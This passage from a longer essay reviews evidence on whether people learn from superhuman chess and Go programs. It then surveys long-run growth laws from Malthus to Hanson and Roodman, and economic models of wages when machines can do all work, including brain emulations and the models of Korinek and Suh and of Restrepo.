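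The old principles therefore survived as rules of thumb, with more exceptions than people had thought, but players had misjudged a great many specific positions. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He also cites a book in which Matthew Sadler and Steve Giddens found conspicuous mistakes in classic games.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

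In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn why a superior engine wins or can only see that it does. They looked inside AlphaZero for patterns that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was absent from human games and a second program could learn it from examples. For each pattern they kept, they collected positions in which it led to the best move.

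Four leading grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 of these positions as puzzles. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Second | 33 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Third | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |
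| Fourth | 38 per cent | 44 per cent |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on small numbers of puzzles. They fit phases of twelve puzzles for the first three players and sixteen for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. The study had no comparison group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realising that the answer would be a surprising move. One of the concepts was not picked up at all. In the later published version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

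*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, raises a different doubt, that grandmasters may miss AlphaZero's moves because finding them takes more calculation than a person can manage, rather than because they lack a concept. This is plausible for some of the puzzles, but it would not easily explain why studying other positions helped, unless the players just learned to calculate strange moves for longer.

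The selection of concepts matters more for the question of opacity, because Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that the second program could not learn. Their study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but not how much. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters failed more than half of the puzzles.

### How Go players changed

Go offers evidence from many more players. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and programs of similar strength became available the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. If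 KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move tended to come earlier after the programs appeared. The table shows how the quality of these new moves changed, in percentage points, with all other moves before superhuman AI as the baseline.

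| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, a player who tried something new usually paid for it. Afterwards new moves were almost as good as the rest.

Memorising the programs' moves may well explain part of the professionals' improvement, but tests by Shin and colleagues make it very unlikely to explain all of it. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a new sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record, so that copying those moves no longer counted as new.

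Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the new moves caused the better play. Professionals all gained access to strong programs at about the same time, so there is no group without them for comparison. For chess, Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) quotes the abstract of a paper by Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta. They treat AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment and claim to provide the first causal evidence that such a program affects how people produce ideas.

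Both games count against the strong claim that people cannot understand superior minds at all. They fit Vinge's mild claim quite well, since people understood part of what the machines did, learned from it and remained far behind. People can learn from a superior player without a full explanation. A Go professional can see that an early invasion of the corner works, try it in other positions and get better at it, without knowing how KataGo arrived at it.

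### What chess leaves out

People had unusually good conditions for learning in these games. The rules are short and fixed, so even an engine's most surprising move is one that people knew was possible. Everyone also knows the goal, and within hours the result shows whether a puzzling sacrifice was brilliant or a mistake. An AI system's recommendation for a new tax policy might be just as hard to understand, but people could wait twenty years for the result and then disagree about whether it was good.

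Winning at chess also gives an engine no power outside the game. It earns no money to spend on better hardware, and people still set the rules and decide who plays. Playing sites use software to catch players who secretly consult an engine, and in 2023 the correspondence federation considered a new tiebreak to make its events more competitive. Human chess probably survived partly because organisers could exclude engines without losing spectators, who had come to watch people. A shipping company that refused to use better machines would have no such protection from its competitors.

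## Three laws of long-run growth: Malthus, von Foerster and Hanson

Old formulas had a good chance of lasting in chess because the rules stayed the same after machines took the lead. Economies have no fixed rules, and they now grow far faster than they did three centuries ago. Several people have nevertheless tried to state a law of growth covering centuries or even millennia. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep wages low. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in 1960 in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, described history as a series of ever faster growth modes.

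### How population growth held wages down

Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, set out his law in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. When wages rise, people marry earlier, have more children and die less often of hunger and disease. The larger population has to live off the same land, so farmers plough poorer soil and each extra worker adds less food than the last. Wages then fall until births and deaths balance again. Malthus called whatever lowers the birth rate, such as late marriage, a "preventive check", and whatever raises the death rate, such as war, disease and extreme poverty, a "positive check". If he was right, a better plough increases the population but doesn't make people richer in the long run. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) applies this account to the whole period from 5000 BC to 1500 in *WEEK 2*, a page from his course on economic history.

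England is a good place to check this, because records of its wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared the two series from 1250 onwards. The simplest version of their model is

real wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α determines how steeply wages fall as workers become more numerous. They estimated it from the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages, and got 0.70. At that value, halving the number of workers raises wages by 62 per cent and doubling it cuts them by 38 per cent.

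| Period | Population of England | Real wages | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 to 1450 | Halved | Rose a great deal | No growth |
| 1450 to 1600 | Recovered | Fell again | No growth |
| 1600 to 1800 | Grew | Rose somewhat, then stagnated | Up 2 per cent a decade |
| 1810 to 1860 | Grew very fast | Rose sharply | Up 5 per cent a decade |

In 1630 wages and population were almost the same as in 1300. If productivity had improved much in between, the same number of people would have earned more, so it seems there was no lasting gain in productivity over those three centuries. After the plague reduced the population, English lords tried to keep labour cheap, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their earlier level. Wages still rose strongly in the 1360s, as Malthus's law implies they should when population falls.

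Builders' wages, however, rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, much more than the formula gives for a halved population. This may be partly because people also worked fewer days, which made labour scarcer still. The date when productivity began to grow is uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues think 1600 is the most likely date, but an earlier series by Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

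### What failed in Malthus's law and what survived

Malthus wrote near the end of the period when English wages fit his theory. They had fallen slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was growing. After 1800 they rose sharply, even as the population grew faster than ever. It increased from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With α still at 0.70 and no productivity growth, that increase would have cut wages by more than half.

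The main change was that land became less important. People, draught animals and firewood had supplied most of the country's energy, and all three needed fields or forests. Coal, which needed neither, provided about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and 92 per cent in 1850, by which time total consumption had risen 28-fold. An extra worker with a steam engine no longer needed much extra land to be useful. In their fuller model, which includes machines and buildings, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860.

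Malthus's loop was also weaker than his conclusion required. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, a doubling of income raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, it took more than a century for the population to recover half of its loss. Steady improvements in productivity could therefore keep wages up for a very long time. In the model, wages settle where

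log of the real wage = μ / (αγ) + a constant

Here μ is the growth of productivity per decade and γ is the response of population growth to income. If μ is zero, the first term disappears and wages return to their old level. The estimates that allow for changes in days worked put γ at 0.09 and α at 0.49. With these values, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles wages in the long run, and 6 per cent quadruples them. With α at 0.22, its value for 1860 in the same version, 6 per cent multiplies them by about 19.

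The same loop can produce either permanent poverty or prosperity, depending on the numbers. The idea that wages must return to a low level was a fitted rule, which held while productivity stood still and land was scarce. The structural rule, that more workers on the same land earn less, survived. It helps to explain why wages stagnated in the late eighteenth century. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation mainly to rapid population growth.

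Malthus's other structural assumption was that richer people have more children. This held for several decades after his death, longer than his law of wages, which failed because of coal. In the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, higher incomes came to mean fewer births, as parents spent more on each child's education and women probably gained more say within marriage.

### An infinite population in November 2026

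Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of most species, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the animals compete for food. But people can talk to each other and cooperate. The three authors therefore suggested that a larger human population might be better at overcoming nature, and so grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that this equation fitted them with a typical error of 7 per cent:

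population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it is 1 per cent a year when 99 years remain and 10 per cent when about ten remain. The formula gives an infinite population when no years remain, which the best fit put at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

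The margin of error is eleven years wide, too wide to justify naming a day. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks von Foerster and his two co-authors were joking about the date, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The three wanted people to control population growth, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". But they took the curve seriously, and claimed that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

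The table compares the equation with estimates that DeLong (1998) gives for the years up to 1950, and with rounded modern figures after that.

| Year | Equation (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1750 | 684 | 720 |
| 1850 | 1,070 | 1,200 |
| 1950 | 2,430 | 2,500 |
| 1960 | 2,790 | 3,000 |
| 2000 | 6,880 | 6,100 |
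| 2020 | 26,600 | 7,800 |

In early October 2026, about five weeks before the date, the equation gives a population of well over a trillion, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

The rows before 1500 show that the famous fit also depended on which historical estimates the authors used. Compared with DeLong's figures, the equation is too low by almost half in the year 1. The date was not very secure either. According to *End of the world in 2026*, a web page that lets readers try other values, a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

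### Why more people once meant faster growth

The 1960 paper offered little beyond cooperation to explain its curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism by combining Malthus with the fact that everyone can use an idea, unlike a piece of food, once one person has come up with it. Once someone has invented the wheel, for example, everyone can use it. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, so its technology should improve about twice as fast.

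Under Malthus's law, better technology then leads to more people. If α is 0.5 and technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, population can grow by 0.2 per cent a year without wages falling, and in Kremer's model it does. When the population has doubled, there are twice as many inventors, so technology improves by 0.2 per cent a year and population grows by 0.4 per cent. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population. This is the power-law equation with an exponent of 2, in which population reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's fitted curve has almost the same exponent, 2.01.

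DeLong reports Kremer's finding that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950. One can check this with DeLong's figures by dividing each period's growth rate by its average population in billions. The result, shown in the last column, would be constant if the two were exactly proportional.

| Period | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 0.12 per cent | 1.3 |
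| 1 to 1000 | 0.04 per cent | 0.2 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.09 per cent | 0.3 |
| 1500 to 1750 | 0.21 per cent | 0.4 |
| 1750 to 1850 | 0.51 per cent | 0.5 |
| 1850 to 1900 | 0.81 per cent | 0.6 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 0.66 per cent | 0.3 |

From the year 1 to 1900, the growth rate rose about eighteenfold while the figure in the last column rose only about threefold, so population size explains much of the acceleration. But population grew nearly three times as fast in the thousand years before Christ as in the thousand years after, even though there were fewer people. The rule is a poor basis for predicting a date because it holds only roughly, and only for part of the record.

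Kremer also tested the mechanism on societies that had no technological contact with each other. Those that started with more people should have progressed faster, and he found that they had. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the shape of one long curve, because it compares separate cases. But there were few such societies, and they differed in much besides population.

The English evidence also suggests that population growth took centuries to consume gains in income, whereas Kremer's second premise, as Collins (2013) summarises it in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, is that it does so rapidly. A delay of centuries matters a great deal in a model that has to get the last fifty years right, though it hardly matters over a million years.

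### How falling birth rates ended the fit

The growth rate of world population has fallen by half since its peak, which Roodman dates to 1968. In most of the world, women had fewer children as living standards rose. Technology kept improving, but parents no longer used the gains to have larger families, so Kremer's feedback loop stopped.

The slowdown took a long time to show in the total, because population had grown so fast in the 1950s and 1960s that it was ahead of the equation when the growth rate turned down. Stuart Umpleby lists a *Science* article from 1987, nineteen years after the peak, titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the doomsday it predicted. Population fell behind only around the end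 of the century.

Comparing the equation with the actual growth rate would have revealed the problem sooner. By 1980 the equation required growth of 2.1 per cent a year and rising, when the actual rate had been falling for over a decade. By 2020 it required 14 per cent. Women of child-bearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so more than half of them would have had to give birth that year even if nobody had died. The length of a pregnancy and the years a child takes to grow up would have stopped the curve before 2026 whatever parents wanted, but parents' choices stopped it much earlier.

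### Hanson's growth modes

World economic output kept growing after population growth slowed, so later writers mostly studied output rather than population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the fast growth in output over the last two centuries might come from continuous acceleration, as in Kremer's model, or from a fundamentally new growth mode. If it was a new mode, there might one day be another.

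Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) takes the second view. It describes two million years of world output as three periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last, and allows the changes between them to be sudden or gradual. In Hanson's preferred fit, farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, perhaps because both needed the same land and labour. Industry grew alongside farming and helped it, so the later change was slow. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, because there could be no economy until a species evolved that could run one.

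The last column of the table shows the doubling time of a next mode if it were faster than industry by the same factor.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Faster than the previous mode by | Doubling time of a next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
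| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

The economy's doubling time fell from 909 years to 6.3 years, a factor of about 144. Another fall by the same factor would bring it to about 16 days, or 2.3 weeks, and the economy would then grow nearly seven million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, such a growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

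Hanson called these suggestions "fantastic", but thought a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic to people who lived before either. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the idea because growth has never been so fast. But it gives no reason to expect the next jump to be the same size as the last two. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

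#### How little two transitions can support

The three estimates in the table agree closely, but one of them compares the growth of brains with that of an economy. The history of world output contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. If these two jumps were random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard calculation would give a 95 per cent range for the next doubling time of about 50 minutes to about 12 years. A doubling time of 12 years would be slower than Hanson's industrial mode. Counting the brain figure as a third case narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks, so most of the apparent precision comes from the most doubtful case. The calculation also assumes that there will be another mode.

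The forecast depends as much on the shape of the model as on the number of cases. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, and its average error of 1.8 per cent was hardly worse than the 1.7 per cent of his preferred version. In that model industry doubles output every 15 years, after an unexplained mode with a doubling time of 58 years. The next mode's doubling time would be anywhere from 18 days to four years. The doubling times forecast by the two models can therefore differ more than a hundredfold.

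Hanson tested both by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. His dates for the next mode support this conclusion. He got three of them by assuming equal growth between transitions, and two of those, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them.

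The preferred model implies that output should have grown roughly 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, on the way to doubling every 6.3 years, but Roodman's figures show that it only doubled. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Twenty years are too few to refute a model covering two million years, but growth has so far not moved towards the rate that Hanson used as the starting point for his forecast of doubling within weeks.

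### Roodman's model and the early figures

Roodman returned to the idea of continuous acceleration, but added chance. His equation lets the economy grow faster as it gets larger, while random shocks such as plagues and wars push it off course. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and ran 10,000 simulated histories. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output reached infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years on either side. In the model, the chance that output would never reach infinity was 1 in 10^69.

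Roodman didn't believe this literally, and had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity less certain. That certainty also depends on the model's equation being correct. He tested the equation by fitting the model to the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations based on earlier data, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. So even the best-fitting curve underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

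A more basic problem is that the early figures in both series rely on Malthus's law, so they can't be used to test it. Roodman's estimate of $1.6 billion for world output in 10,000 BC comes from multiplying about 4 million people by $400 each, roughly the income needed to survive. Hanson's series is also based on the assumption that income per person stayed roughly constant for most of history.

The population estimates are not independent either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (2023) explains that Angus Maddison's widely used figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used the same atlas, DeLong used Kremer, and Hanson used DeLong. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." If these series agree because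 they share a source, their agreement isn't evidence that the source is reliable.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He argued that the early figures are too unreliable to establish this, and that a single great change around the Industrial Revolution would explain the more reliable figures about as well. His criticism seems right about the curves. It weakens the case for Kremer's mechanism less, because the mechanism could have operated even if nobody can now reconstruct the growth rate of 3000 BC. But without a reliable curve, nobody can use the mechanism to calculate a date for the singularity.

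### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why patterns in economic data often fail when people try to rely on them. Suppose past figures show that unemployment is low in years when prices rise quickly. A government might then try to reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster every year. But workers would come to expect this and ask for higher wages, employers would have no reason to hire more people, and the pattern, which had depended on people being surprised, would disappear. Lucas concluded that economists should model what people want and what constrains them, since these are more likely to stay the same when policy changes.

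Lucas was writing about government policy, but his point also applies when technology or custom changes. Malthus's law of wages depended on producers needing land for almost everything, and it failed when they turned to coal. The 1960 equation failed when parents chose smaller families, because it assumed they would raise more children when they could afford to. The first law failed because growth sped up and the second because it slowed down, so always expecting more change, or always less, would not correct such laws.

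Kremer's model had a mechanism and was much closer to what Lucas recommended than von Foerster's was, but it relied on the same link between income and births and went wrong at the same time. Still, a mechanism lets forecasters know what to watch. Someone who knew that the curve depended on large families could have begun to doubt it in the 1970s, a quarter of a century before the population figures fell below it. Forecasters using Hanson's model have no similar sign to watch for, because nothing in it explains why each growth mode should be about 150 to 250 times faster than the last.

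Kremer's loop stopped when parents no longer turned extra income into more children, but AI might restart it. If AI systems could do research as well as people can, a company could spend extra income on computers to add researchers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Falling birth rates would then no longer hold growth back, although the growing difficulty of finding new ideas still might. Open Philanthropy's report treats idea-based models like Kremer's as one reason to think that advanced AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

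## Wages when machines can do all work: Hanson's emulation economy and later models

If AI made the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year, people who live on wages might get none of the gain. Wages in rich countries have risen roughly in line with output per worker for a century or more. Several economists have asked whether this would continue once machines could do every job. They answer with ordinary economics, so their work also bears on Vinge's claim that people would have to discard their models.

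### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson, who in 1998 had asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable", later wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by machines as able as people. The machines are brain emulations, or "ems". To make one, technicians would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model in which each cell responds to signals as the original did. If the model were good enough, it would have that person's memories, skills and habits.

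An em is a human mind running on different hardware, so much of what economists and psychologists know about people should apply to it. Hanson covers only an early period, in which people can copy an em but cannot take it apart or merge it with another. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because economists make their best predictions from supply and demand. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) says he gives relatively ordinary answers to questions that scare most academics away, but calls the book too conservative for later eras, when stranger minds might dominate. In Vinge's terms, ems are weakly superhuman at most, so Hanson predicts what happens after only one kind of singularity.

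Hanson's central prediction, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, is that wages would fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware". Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, and an em of her costs $2 an hour to run. The first firm to own the em can charge $49 and keep nearly all of it. But anyone with a copy can make another for the price of a computer, and each copy is profitable at any wage above $2, so firms keep adding copies and undercutting each other until the wage is close to $2. The accountant's wage was safe before only because training another accountant takes years. Total output would soar even as wages fell, because the number of workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

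This is Malthus's mechanism with copying in place of births. Caplan calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological people, but thinks it would work for minds that people can copy like software. Parents eventually stopped having more children when their incomes rose, whereas a firm that owns an em has reason to keep copying it as long as each new copy earns more than it costs.

### What supply and demand leaves open

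Wages fall if copying is cheap, many sellers compete, and ems do the work as well as people. The rest of Hanson's scenario depends on further assumptions about law, psychology and property.

A government could limit the number of copies, require an em's consent to each copy, or set a minimum wage for ems. Economists can estimate how each rule would affect wages, but they cannot use supply and demand to predict which rules governments would adopt.

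The psychological assumption is that ems would work on these terms. A reader of Econlib objected that an emulated brain would immediately demand the same treatment as any other human brain, which would remove the economic case for making one. The objection would be strong if employers needed ems of ordinary people, but copies of a single mind could fill a whole profession, so employers need only a few people whose copies would accept. If one person in a million were both able and willing, employers would have about 8,000 minds to choose from. It is harder to know whether a copy would still be willing once it was someone else's property.

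Property matters because a wage of $2 an hour might pay for an em's hardware and electricity but not for a person's food and rent. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely about the outcome. Wages would fall to subsistence level for people and machines alike, but people, by then a tiny fraction of the population, might still live well. They could do so only on income from what they owned. If the economy grew a hundredfold and share prices kept pace, someone with $50,000 in shares would end up with $5 million, while someone with only a salary would lose that salary. Dourado writes in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that anyone without capital would live at subsistence.

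Caplan liked the book much less than this conclusion. On Econlib (2016) he wrote that he could have suspended his disbelief about the technology if Hanson had reasoned from it rigorously, but he thought Hanson had not. He wanted Hanson to spend far more time defending his basic assumptions against the alternatives, and complained that he used words such as "conservatism" in unusual senses. Hanson replied that explaining every other use of each term would have made the book much more tedious. That is a fair answer about vocabulary, but it does not address the complaint about assumptions.

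The two also disagreed about how alarming the prediction is. Hanson points out that almost all animals, and almost all people until a few hundred years ago, have lived near subsistence. Caplan answers on Econlib that Hanson's attempts to calm his readers consistently backfire. Hanson's point shows that such a life is possible and can include much that people value. But most people today would regard a return to the wages of 1700 as a disaster, and would take little comfort from knowing that their ancestors lived on them.

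Bayesian Investor most doubted the assumption that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. If people can build capable machines without copying a brain, they may well do that first, and progress in language models suggests they will. This weakens the book's claims that depend on ems being human, such as those about how they would behave with friends or at work. It hardly affects the argument about wages, which applies to any machine that is cheap to copy and does the work as well as a person.

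### How wages and productivity can part

Machines can raise or lower wages, depending on whether they complement workers or substitute for them. A crane complements its driver, because a better crane lets the driver move more and makes an hour of driving worth more. A crane that drives itself is a substitute. If it does the job for $2 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work.

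Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate for researchers and computing power. Below 1, labour and machines are gross complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other. Above 1, they are gross substitutes. If the elasticity is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and a firm cares only about which is cheaper. Trammell and Korinek write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that the elasticity for the economy as a whole is probably no higher than 1 today. The latest edition of their review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

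Wages rise with productivity when machines complement workers, but they may not rise at all when machines are perfect substitutes, because wages depend on what an extra worker adds. Suppose a firm has 10 workers and 990 machines, and each produces $2 of goods an hour. Output is $2,000 an hour, or $200 per worker. But if one worker leaves, the firm loses only $2 an hour, so that is the most it will pay a worker. If it buys 1,000 more machines, output per worker doubles to $400, but the most it will pay is still $2.

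This argument does not establish the $2 figure, however. If the machine costs $40 an hour, people can earn up to $40. The later models are largely attempts to work out what the machine would cost, how much work it would leave to people, and what else would be scarce.

### Korinek and Suh's race between machines and tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can do.) People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those up to a level of complexity that rises as computers improve. The tasks are complements.

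New jobs do not keep wages from falling in this model, because they only combine old tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. A machine that can do all these tasks can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

Automation raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The table applies Korinek and Suh's equation to an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Output and the wage both start at 1.

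| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 per cent |
| All | 11 | 1 | 9 per cent |

Wages rise with output until machines can do about 70 per cent of the tasks. Between 70 and 90 per cent, output grows by about half while wages fall by about three-quarters. Wages finish most of their fall before machines can do everything. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, too few remain to occupy all the workers, so some go back to tasks that machines also do and earn what a machine earns. The turn is even sharper if the tasks are stronger complements. In an example with an elasticity of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that total wages climb until machines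 can do about 80 per cent of the tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent. In both cases, a rule fitted to the long rise in wages would match the data very well until the turn, then fail within a few more steps of automation.

The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, high returns would encourage people to build more machines, which would raise wages as long as enough tasks remained that machines couldn't do. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

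In the first scenario, business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Some tasks always remain, and output and wages grow for ever. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts output growth in this case at about 2 per cent a year. In the next two, the AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after five, the range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Output then grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse, however much people save. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover once people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

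Society might reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people even if machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even when full automation was technically possible. Slowing automation could also help workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

### Restrepo's price for a replaceable worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks where wages end up if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while live performance is probably supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it.

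A worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a surgeon for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, the surgeon earns $40. Wages therefore stay above zero even though machines can do everything. But they stop growing with the economy, because extra computing power adds to output without making a surgeon harder to replace. The same limit applies to people who do supplementary work, because firms would replace them with computers if their wages rose above the cost of the computing power required.

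How fast labour's share of income would fall depends on the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, or one for every 800 people in the world, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, and at that pace there would be one virtual researcher per person in about eight years. It would take about sixteen if the brain does a thousand times more computing than they assume, the top of Restrepo's range. In Restrepo's model, labour would receive at most half of all income once there was one virtual researcher per person, and at most a ninth two and a half years later. The calculation assumes that the software exists and that the chips keep multiplying, and neither is certain. It suggests that, once machines could do all work, their small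 number would protect labour's share for years rather than generations.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were not, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and earn more than outside it. But the proof compares the new economy with one that has no computing power at all. Today's workers already earn more because they use computers, so the proof does not rule out a large fall from today's wages. Likewise, the wage in the table above never falls below its starting value of 1, yet it ends almost four-fifths below its peak. Restrepo points out that the argument fails if production needs some other scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete for it with the rest of the economy. He thinks this is less of a problem than it might be, since AI would also help people get more land and energy.

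Wages could reach their final level smoothly or abruptly, depending on what limits automation. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate gradually, workers move to tasks that still pay, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better software, they adopt each advance at once. Pay in a profession then drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last of its tasks, because its members have no tasks left to move to.

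### Why the models disagree about wages

Trammell and Korinek's review helps explain these differences. In most of the cases it covers, wages depend on how closely machines resemble workers and on whether land or some other resource is in fixed supply.

If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for human workers, wages rise rapidly. As machines multiply, whatever a person does slightly differently becomes relatively scarce and therefore more valuable. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as local workers, wages return to their old level once people have built enough houses, tools and factories for the larger population. If their skills differ, some local workers may lose, but local workers as a whole gain.

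Land changes this, because machines need space and energy too, and each new machine leaves less of both for every other worker, human or mechanical. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and all new technology goes into making machines better, wages fall towards zero, which can happen even while output keeps growing. This is the closest of their cases to Malthus's own.

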